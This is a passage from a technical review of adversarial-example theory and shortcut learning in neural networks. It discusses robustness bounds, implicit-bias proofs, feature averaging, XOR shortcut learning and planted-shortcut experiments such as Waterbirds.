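Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions in which human annotators tended to disagree about the label, as they do about the images that networks get wrong. For classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time achieved 66%. Ambiguous images seem to explain part of the vulnerability, but a gap of 16 points remains. The true gap may be larger, since a better search could find a region with a higher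 limit.

### A theorem that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the premise that the classifier makes errors. They treat an image as a point in a cube with d dimensions, because each of its d values lies between 0 and 1. The classifier divides the cube into one region per class. Choose a class whose region fills no more than half the cube, and draw a random image from that class. With a probability of at least

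1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image or changes its answer after some perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε.

The proof starts from the part of the cube outside the class's region. This part fills at least half the cube, so by concentration of measure, almost every point in the cube is within ε of it. The remaining points fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube, and only images among them are safe. The probability that a random image of the class is among them is at most their volume multiplied by U, the peak density of the class.

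U measures how concentrated the class is compared with an even spread over the whole cube. A class that fills the cube evenly has U = 1, and a class spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube has U = 1,000. With U = 1, a perturbation of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.3% of images. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation of that length typically changes each value by 0.0026, less than one step of an 8-bit file. Raising U to a million makes little difference, since a length of 2.2 is then enough for 98% of images.

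But U can be far greater than a million. Suppose that images of some class use only the darker half of each value's range. This seemingly mild restriction confines the class to a fraction 1/2ᵈ of the cube, so U is at least 2ᵈ. With 150,528 values, 2ᵈ has more than 45,000 digits. The bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, a typical change of 0.47 per value, which is enough to turn almost any picture grey.

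The theorem has limited relevance even when U is small because it counts every change of answer as an error, assuming that the original label still applies. If several classes filled the cube evenly, a short step could lead to a member of another class, and the new answer might be right.

The theorem also gives much weaker guarantees for ℓ∞ attacks such as the one on the panda. The same formula applies, with ε as an ℓ∞ limit, and at ε = 0.03 the result is below zero even with U = 1. The guarantee has to be weak because some classifiers do resist small ℓ∞ changes. For example, a classifier might only check whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. If that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an attacker has to change it by 0.25 on average, which is a tiny ℓ2 distance for a large image but a big ℓ∞ change.

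### Larger copies of the same digits

U usually changes when the resolution does, so the theorem doesn't imply that larger images are easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 length of the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, so the change per pixel stays the same.

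The reason is that a classifier for the large digits can average each block and then apply a classifier for small digits. Averaging turns a perturbation of length bε on the large digit into one of length at most ε on the small one. In the bound, U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

Ordinary networks did not achieve this. Shafahi and colleagues found them much easier to attack on the large digits, which they attributed to weak training. Adversarially trained networks followed the prediction closely: the perturbations needed to attack them doubled in length each time the side of the image doubled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training on enlarged photographs.

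Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets of almost equal dimension, CIFAR-10 with 3,072 values per image and enlarged images of digits with 3,136. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that photographs of animals and vehicles vary in many more ways than digits do, so their classes are more spread out and U is smaller. This is plausible, but they didn't measure U for either dataset.

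### When robust classification is possible

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They proved that if a classifier withstands perturbations of ℓ2 length ε on all but a share δ of inputs, then at least one class must have a share 1 − δ of its images inside a set whose volume is at most

C · exp(−dε)

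where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Pal and colleagues call this property concentration, which is confusing because it defeats the arguments from concentration of measure. A better name, from later work, is localization.

If a class's region is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the safe inputs are those more than ε from its surface. They form a smaller ball with (1 − ε)ᵈ of the volume, which is where the exponential comes from. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion. For the class to be robustly classified, almost all of its inputs have to lie in that smaller ball.

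Localization is necessary for robustness, apart from trivial cases, but it isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that a robust classifier exists if each class lies almost entirely inside its own set and hardly any of the class comes within 2ε of another class's set. This classifier assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's set.

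They give an example on a sphere in which one class lies within 0.1 of a chosen point P and the other is spread evenly over the rest. The first class is so dense near P that its peak density is infinite, which makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound uninformative. Its members' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so if the boundary is at 0.1, only a tenth of the class is within 0.01 of it, however many dimensions the sphere has. Almost all of the other class is much farther away, near the equator. A flat boundary is enough to separate the classes this way, so neither the high dimension nor the linearity of the classifier makes it fragile.

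Some evidence suggests that real image classes are well separated. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest distance between images with different labels. The distance was 0.212 for CIFAR-10, compared with a usual attack size of 0.031. It was 0.737 for MNIST, compared with 0.1, and 0.094 for street-view house numbers, compared with 0.031. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, any of these images would still be closer to its original than to any image of another class after an attack of the usual size.

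These distances are between images in a finite collection, and a larger collection would contain closer pairs. A classifier that is robust on the collected images may also be inaccurate on new ones. Pal and colleagues note a similar limit to their own result, which proves that a robust classifier exists but not that any efficient procedure can find it.

### Measuring localization at several resolutions

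Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, tested both sides of this argument in June 2026. Instead of enlarging small images, they shrank large ones, so that the higher resolutions contained real detail. They used three image sets:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
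- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator

To measure localization, they drew a box around all the images of a class. They aligned the box with the directions in which the images vary most and least, which makes it a much tighter fit than a box aligned with the pixel axes. The estimate is

λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d

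The typical width of the box is e^(−λ) when each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the typical width fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose on the other two sets, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. It should rise somewhat for any photograph, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution increases.

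The rate of increase is uncertain. A box in d dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than d images, and a VegSeed class has only 300. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering it, which gave 30,000 images per class. This is barely more than the 27,648 dimensions at 96 × 96. With so few samples, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. Even if the images were independent and varied equally in all directions, this error would add about 0.4 to λ at 96 × 96 and almost nothing at 32 × 32. Versions of the same 300 photographs are not independent, so the true effect is probably larger.

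The uncertainty hardly matters for Shafahi and colleagues' bound. If a class fits into a box of volume e^(−λd), its peak density U must be at least e^(λd). Let γ be the mean squared error, or the average squared change per value, so that ε² = dγ. The bound, with a misprint in the published exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, becomes

1 − exp(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ))

When d is large, the bound is informative only if πγ is greater than λ. With λ = 0.80, γ would have to exceed about 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the pixel range. The successful attacks in the study had a γ of 0.0007 or less, so πγ was several hundred times too small. The bound would be informative for these attacks only if the estimates of λ were too high by a similar factor.

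This doesn't show that robust classifiers exist for these images, and the theorems leave open whether they do. A box around each class gives little information about the gaps between classes. On ResynthDB at 96 × 96, λ was 2.70 for an average class and 2.46 for the whole dataset, so the box around an average class is not much narrower than the box around all the images.

### What 192 networks did

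Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of the three image sets, four resolutions, four designs and four kinds of training. The images were 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels per side. Three of the designs were convolutional (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50), and the fourth was CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions, with a small classifier added on top. They trained each design in the ordinary way and with each of three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input.

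For every correctly classified test image, they followed the gradient in small steps until the network's answer changed. They recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of these attacks had succeeded. For the most robust network at each resolution, this error fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB as the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension rises.

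This conclusion depends on how one measures the perturbation. The mean squared error is an average over all the values in an image, while the ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of that error and the number of values. For the ordinary CLIP model on VegSeed, the mean squared error fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ on 64 × 64 images to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ on 400 × 400 images, but the number of values rose from 12,288 to 480,000, so the ℓ2 length grew from 0.15 to 0.29.

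| Image set and network | Mean squared error, 64 × 64 | Mean squared error, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, ordinary CLIP | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |
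| ResynthDB, ordinary MobileNet | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.30 | 0.20 |

On VegSeed and Food-30, the total length needed was greater at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64 for every design and every kind of training, so the larger images were harder to attack by this measure.

Both measures are valid, but they suit different questions. The change per pixel is closer to what a person might notice. It is also the right measure for comparing these networks with the enlarged digits, where fooling the best possible classifier takes the same change per pixel at any resolution. By that measure, these networks became less robust as the images grew. The total length is the right measure for comparing them with a network with random weights, where the shortest successful perturbation has about the same length at any resolution, so the mean squared error should fall 39-fold. For the most robust networks it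 fell 6- to 23-fold, which is between the two cases.

The CLIP results need a further correction because the model resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it. Its input dimension is therefore always 150,528, and only the number of values the attacker controls varies. With a 64 × 64 image, the attacker controls 12,288 values, about a twelfth of the number the network receives. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies the attacker's number of dimensions separately, by keeping the network's input dimension fixed and confining the perturbation to subspaces of different sizes.

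If resizing leaves the mean squared error roughly unchanged, as it does for smooth patterns, the perturbation that reaches CLIP has a length of about 0.51 for the 64 × 64 images and 0.16 for the 400 × 400 ones. This length falls threefold, whereas the lengths in the table rise. Fawzi and colleagues' rule for an attacker with limited directions predicts a fall by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The CLIP results may therefore depend more on how many directions the attacker can use than on the network's input dimension.

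Results were similar for attacks that aim for a particular wrong class. Averaged over target classes, they needed two to four times the mean squared error of attacks that accept any wrong answer. The absolute difference in mean squared error shrank as resolution rose, but the difference in total perturbation length on Food-30 grew from about 1.7 to 3.2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that the relative difference should vanish in high dimension, but their proof assumes a bounded peak density, which their measurements contradict.

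ResynthDB is the only image set on which some networks became easier to attack by both measures. The mean squared error needed for an attack fell 92-fold for the ordinary MobileNet and 132-fold for the ordinary ResNet-50. A 39-fold fall would have kept the perturbation's length constant, so the length needed also fell. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues. To identify which generator made a picture, a network probably has to use faint traces in the fine detail, which shrinking the picture to 64 × 64 would largely remove. Larger versions preserve more of these traces, but a small perturbation is enough to reverse the evidence they give.

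## Proofs about which features training selects

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists for well-separated classes, but their theorem doesn't show how to find it. Researchers have now proved that, for some simple kinds of data, gradient descent ends at a fragile classifier even though a robust one would fit the training examples just as well. Related proofs show that training can favor a shortcut over a feature that always predicts the correct label.

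### Implicit bias

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways. Gradient descent tends to find certain solutions, even though the loss has no term that favors them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

Suppose a network gives each input x a score N(x), whose sign is the predicted class. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−yN(x))), where y is the correct class, +1 or −1. This loss approaches zero as yN(x) grows but never reaches it. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every parameter quadruples all the scores without changing any predicted class. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of the parameter vector θ, meaning the proportions between the parameters.

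Lyu and Li, and then Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where this direction ends up. It approaches one that satisfies the standard necessary conditions for solving this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. A network that meets them has a large margin in parameter space, which means its scores are high relative to the size of its parameters, but it may not be the best possible solution. The theorem applies to gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, after infinitely long training.

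For a linear classifier, maximising this margin also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, but for a neural network it doesn't always do so.

### Three networks that fit the same points

In this example, inputs have 10,000 dimensions and there are 100 training points, 50 in each class. Each point has the value 100 on its own axis and zero on every other axis. All three networks below give every positive point a score of exactly 1 and every negative point a score of exactly −1.

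| Design | What each neuron computes before the ReLU | Smallest ½‖θ‖² | Shortest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with a threshold | 0.02 × its point's value − 1 | 100 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, no threshold | 0.01 × its point's value | 1.0 | 14 |
| One neuron per class | 0.01 × the sum of the class's 50 values | 0.14 | 10 |

The network with the smallest parameters is the most fragile. An attacker can bring its score at a positive point to zero by lowering all 50 positive values by 1 and raising all 50 negative values by 1. The positive neuron's output falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative neuron's rises from 0 to 0.5, although the point's own value only falls from 100 to 99. The same change hardly affects the network with thresholds, because its other neurons stay off until their values pass 50. Many weak effects add up here too, but each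 direction is a strong feature for its own point, and the network weakens it by adding it to 49 others.

The two designs with one neuron per point come from *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022). In their version, with d points in d dimensions, a change of length 2.8 takes the score of the network without thresholds from 1 to −1, however large d is, while the network with thresholds withstands changes of length up to √d/2.

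### Why the margin conditions imply fragility

Vardi and colleagues proved that every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions is fragile when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to each other and each class makes up a fixed share of them. For m such examples of length √d, a network with one neuron per example can fit the data so that changing any answer takes a perturbation of order √d, about the distance between examples. But for any network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough.

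The proof starts from the form that the weights must take under the KKT conditions. A neuron is positive if it adds to the score and negative if it subtracts from it. A positive neuron's weight vector is a sum of the positive examples that activate it, minus a sum of the negative ones that do, each with its own coefficient. For a negative neuron, the signs are reversed. Because the examples are nearly perpendicular, the others can contribute little to any one example's score, and Vardi and colleagues show that every example has a score of exactly 1 or −1.

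They then add up all the positive examples, subtract all the negative ones, and scale the result to get a vector z. Subtracting z from a positive example doesn't increase the input of any positive neuron, and it raises the input of the negative ones. Some negative neurons may start off, so the first part of the move only brings them up to the point where they switch on. The KKT conditions limit how far below that point they can be. The rest of the move lowers the score from 1 to −1 or less.

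The same perturbation z works on every example, with its sign reversed for negative examples. In this it resembles the universal perturbations that fool real networks. Because z depends only on the training data, it works on any two-layer network that training could reach, so the proof also offers an explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks.

The theorem applies only to small training sets, with up to about d/3 examples if they are exactly perpendicular and about √d if they are random, ignoring logarithmic factors. Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets of random points, with up to d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples ended up on or near the margin, and one perturbation much shorter than √d changed the network's answers on all of those. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. The labels in these experiments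 were random, so the networks memorised them and learned nothing that would apply to new inputs.

### Networks that are right on new data and still fragile

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed that limitation by replacing single points with clusters. The data form k equally common clusters, each with one label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and every input is a centre plus random noise. The proof needs only enough training examples to include every cluster, which is somewhat more than k.

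Every network that meets the KKT conditions then classifies almost all new inputs correctly, however many neurons it has. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's classification of almost all these inputs. A network with one neuron and one threshold per cluster is also accurate, and it withstands any perturbation up to √d/8.

When the clusters are tight, the simple rule of giving each new input the label of its nearest training example is also robust, since fooling it takes a perturbation of order √d. Robust classification is therefore easy on this data, and the trained network is fragile because of how it combines the clusters. Near any input, it responds to changes in all k cluster directions at once, while the network with thresholds responds only to changes in one cluster's direction.

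The proof's conditions are demanding. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise has standard deviation 1 in each direction, the inequality that Frei and colleagues assume holds for ten clusters only when d exceeds about 50 million, so the theorem doesn't cover images of ordinary size with that much noise. With less noise, the required d is much smaller, and the behaviour may well begin at a smaller d than the proof requires.

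### Feature averaging

The KKT results describe the end of training but don't show what the neurons compute. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed ordinary gradient descent step by step on similar data in *Feature Averaging*. If the weights start very small, then after a finite number of steps every positive neuron points along the average of the positive cluster centres, and every negative neuron along the average of the negative ones. The trained network is therefore close to the one-neuron-per-class design in the table and is equally vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

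The proof requires exactly perpendicular cluster centres, an input dimension d of at least order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters (ten billion for ten clusters), and a learning rate of at most order 1/d². The averaging doesn't seem to depend on such extreme values. Li and colleagues also saw it in a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and a learning rate of 0.001, about 10,000 times larger than 1/d².

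If averaging is the problem, labels that separate the clusters should help. Li and colleagues proved that when a network is trained to identify the cluster, each neuron learns the centre of one cluster. Adding up the network's probabilities for the clusters in each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that identifies every cluster correctly but is still fragile, so finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Gradient descent avoids that solution, so its implicit bias helps in this case.

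They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A standard network trained on all ten labels was more robust on the two-group task than one trained only on the two group labels. The same was true for telling odd digits from even ones. But networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes are still easy to attack, so averaging over named classes explains only part of why networks are fragile. Each class may contain clusters that nobody has labelled, though the experiment doesn't show that.

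### An activation function that keeps clusters apart

In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) change the network instead of the labels. They raise each ReLU's output to a power p and divide it by a power of the weight vector's length, so that a neuron responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

In the 100-point example, the attack raises each of 50 unrelated values to 1% of a full-sized one. An ordinary ReLU passes on the 1% from each, which adds up to half of the original score. With p = 3, each contributes 0.000001, and all 50 contribute 0.00005. A classifier with one such neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of size up to about 71, half the distance between two points, compared with 10 for the averaging network.

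The change also affects which features the network learns. Early in training, an ordinary ReLU neuron gives equal weight to every example that activates it, which pulls it towards the class average. With p = 3, examples closer to the neuron's current direction get more weight, so it moves towards a single cluster. Min and Vidal proved only part of this in 2024 and supported the rest with a simulation of ten clusters, in which ordinary neurons learned the two class averages and the modified ones learned all ten centres. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow on a modified network finds a classifier with the greatest possible robustness for such data, without adversarial training.

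On real handwritten digits, networks that sorted odd from even also became more robust as p increased. But their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the exact mechanism in the theory can't explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the networks kept more distinct patterns within each class, and their measurements of the hidden layer support this.

### Learning a shortcut before the true rule

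In the cluster models, every feature is real evidence of the class. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network that can learn either a true rule or a shortcut. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. Under the true rule, exclusive or (XOR), the label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same. The third value is the shortcut. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of cases (the majority group) and is its opposite in the remaining fraction λ (the minority group). All other values are random noise.

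XOR is always right and the third value is not, but XOR is harder to learn because neither of the first two values predicts anything alone. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a fresh random batch of examples at each step. They proved that learning goes through these phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the third value takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the score.
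2. That weight then grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but they start with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's answer on a typical input is simply the third value.
3. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the growth of the shortcut slows and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

The XOR weights stall because the network already gives majority examples high scores, so these examples hardly affect the gradient. Minority examples still produce large gradients, but there are too few of them to prevent the stall. The third value also dominates each neuron so much that the first two rarely determine whether the neuron switches on, and a ReLU network can only learn XOR through that switching.

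LaBonte and Muthukumar continued the analysis for about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to 0% on the minority group. Average accuracy on data like the training data is therefore about 1 − λ, which is close to 100% when λ is small.

The last phase of the proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share has to shrink as the dimension grows. If λ stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing when the pull from the many majority examples balances the pull from the few minority ones. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the XOR feature then grows at a rate of

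2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 when it makes up 1%, so XOR takes over four times as long to catch up with the smaller minority. In simulations with a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons had learned XOR, while others still represented the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

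In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) also found that training learns shortcuts first, using a different method based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on the two inputs, taken with respect to the parameters.

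For n training examples and one output, the kernel is an n × n table. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the examples, and training learns each pattern separately at a speed set by its eigenvalue. In an extremely wide network the kernel stays constant during training. With squared error as the loss, the remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue κ after time t is then

e^(−ηκt) × the initial error

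where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error has fallen to 1% when the other's is still 63%.

Lim and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for a linear network on clustered data. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, each cluster's eigenvalue is the average noise variance plus the cluster's share of the data times the squared length of its centre. Bigger clusters therefore come first. Suppose waterbirds on water and landbirds on land each make up 45% of a set of photographs, and the two unusual combinations make up 5% each. If the centres have length 1 and the average noise variance is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 for the common clusters and 0.15 for the rare ones.

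Training longer doesn't remove the difference. The best linear classifier under squared error gives a weight of 0.82 to the directions of the common clusters and 0.33 to those of the rare ones. It misclassifies about 2% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. If the noise had a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.1, all the weights would be close to 1. The imbalance is probably worse in real pictures, because a waterbird on land looks much like a landbird on land. When cluster centres are close together, the feature that separates them has a small eigenvalue, so the model learns it late.

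Researchers had previously attributed shortcuts to margin maximisation. To test this, Lim and colleagues analysed a training method that penalises large scores. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one given by minimising squared error. That boundary still favours the common clusters, so margin maximisation can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

They also looked at ResNet-18, a standard image network, on real photographs. The leading patterns of its kernel matched a shortcut label better than the true label for both birds and hair colour. This evidence is only suggestive, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, and a kernel can adapt during training to whatever the network learns.

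### What carries over to large networks

All of these proofs concern shallow or linear networks, and the cluster results assume that the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. Raw photographs don't form such clusters, but their features in the later layers of a deep network may. When Li and colleagues trained only the last two layers of an image network on two merged groups of classes, the neurons averaged the class features. But the proofs don't show how easily an attacker can produce a small change in those features by making a small change to the pixels.

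Another gap between theory and practice is that some proofs describe only the limit of infinite training time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards zero, the most robust position, but its distance from zero shrinks only as 1/ln t after t steps. The distance reached after 1,000 steps is halved only after about a million steps, and halved again only after about a trillion. A proof that training ends at a robust network may therefore mean little in practice, and so may the proofs by Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues that it ends at a fragile one. Vardi and colleagues had to reduce the loss below 10⁻³⁰ in their experiments to approach the limit. The results on feature averaging and XOR avoid this problem because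 they hold after a finite number of steps.

### One mechanism or two

Both sets of proofs involve the average of the training inputs after each is multiplied by its label. In the cluster models, this average combines all the cluster centres, and the attack moves an input in its direction. In the XOR model, the average is 1 − 2λ for the third value and zero for every other, so it points exactly along the shortcut. In both cases, training from small weights first picks up whatever is correlated with the label in this additive way. It doesn't similarly favour a rule that needs a threshold for each cluster or a combination of two values.

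The averaging network is fragile because it adds up many directions, but it has no shortcut, since all its features are real and it is right on nearly every new input. The XOR network is wrong on almost the whole minority group, but it isn't especially fragile. An attacker has to change the third value by about 1 to reach its boundary. A network that had learned XOR correctly would be about as fragile, since changing one of the first two values by 1 would reach its boundary.

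The remedies also differ. In the cluster models, the clusters are already equally common, so rebalancing the data would not make the averaging network robust, but using finer labels or a different activation function does. In the XOR model, a larger minority group allows the network to learn the true rule.

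## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

The XOR proof concerns a two-layer network and synthetic data. To find out whether ordinary networks also learn a shortcut instead of a better rule, researchers plant a shortcut in images or other data, train a network on them and test which features it uses. Because the researchers choose how well the planted feature predicts the label, they can calculate how much the network should rely on it, which isn't possible for the marks on a hospital's X-rays.

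### Planting a feature and breaking its link

The experimenter adds a feature that matches the label at a chosen rate, for example by tinting 90% of the pictures in one class red and 90% of those in the other green. After training the network on these pictures as usual, the experimenter changes the test pictures so that the feature no longer matches the label at that rate, and measures how far accuracy falls.

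One way to break the link between tint and class is to give each test picture the tint of another picture chosen at random. If the two classes are equally common, half the pictures then have a tint from the wrong class, and a network that uses only the tint scores 50%. If every picture is instead given the wrong tint, that network scores 0%. A network that does not use the tint keeps its original accuracy in both tests.

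A fall in accuracy proves that the network uses the feature, but the network may use others as well. To check, the experimenter shuffles everything except the planted feature. The experimenter can also train another network on data without the planted feature to see whether it can learn the remaining features. If it can't, that may be why the first network ignored them.

### A digit joined to a photograph

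Shah, Tamuly and colleagues ran all of these checks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They made each image by joining a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. Images in one class had a 0 and a car, and those in the other had a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pairs of digits and vehicles classified new pairs perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits, but shuffling the vehicles changed neither the accuracy nor the distribution of the networks' scores. Yet GoogLeNet could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

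*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with 256 passes through the training data and still found a reliance on the digits. This is expected because learning stalls once using the digits has brought the loss close to zero, much as it did in the XOR proof.

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain away, because the simple feature was sometimes wrong. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. One number was the simple feature, and a single cut-off on it separated the classes correctly 95% of the time. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternated in seven bands, so a classifier using any one of them needed six cut-offs but could then classify every input correctly.

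Fully connected networks trained on these lists scored 94% to 95% on new data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced this to 50%. The same networks scored 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature before training, so including it made them about five percentage points less accurate, even though it was informative. The networks trained with the simple feature were right on 98% to 99.9% of the training examples. This is more than they could achieve with that feature alone, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands.

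These shortcuts also made the networks easier to attack. A classifier that used all 50 numbers could have a large margin, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once, but one that uses a single number has only that number's margin. When Shah and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for a network trained on the joined images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit half.

In these experiments, the same preference causes both kinds of error, but the network is fragile because it uses too few features, whereas in the cluster proofs it is fragile because it adds up too many directions.

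### Waterbirds and the worst group

The best-known planted shortcut is the image background in a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show waterbirds on land, the smallest of the four groups formed by bird type and background.

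Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the network does worst on. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 97.3% of new pictures on average but only 60.0% of those in the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so a 40% error rate on that group would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

Average accuracy, unlike worst-group accuracy, also depends on how common each group is. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) notes that the 5,794 test pictures contain the groups in different proportions from the training pictures.

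The ResNet-50 had classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. After much shorter training, the same kind of network averaged 93.8% accuracy but was right on only 6.7% of the worst group, close to the 0% that a classifier using only the background would score. Further training raised accuracy on the worst group to 60.0% on new pictures, so the network also learned something about the birds rather than only memorising the exceptions.

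Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, linked the errors that remain to memorisation. They analysed a linear model and found that, when it is large enough to fit every example, it tends towards the solution that memorises the fewest. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the pictures with misleading backgrounds, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise those where the bird is hard to identify. The network can therefore come to rely on the background if that leaves fewer pictures to memorise, even though a person would consider the background the wrong evidence.

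Because the smallest group has so few pictures, worst-group results also depend on which pictures are in the training set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed how the minority pictures were divided between training and testing, and methods that had done well on the usual division failed.

### Predictivity and availability

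A network might use an image's background because the background predicts the label well or because it is easy to detect. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, designed experiments to separate these two explanations. They define a feature's predictivity as the share of cases in which it indicates the correct label, and its availability as how easily a network can extract it from the input.

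Each of their inputs contains a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, which are two noisy numbers whose signs predict the label:

x = α_c w_c z_c + α_s w_s z_s

Here w_c and w_s are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and α_c and α_s set the size of each feature. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but adds no information, because it scales the signal and its noise by the same factor.

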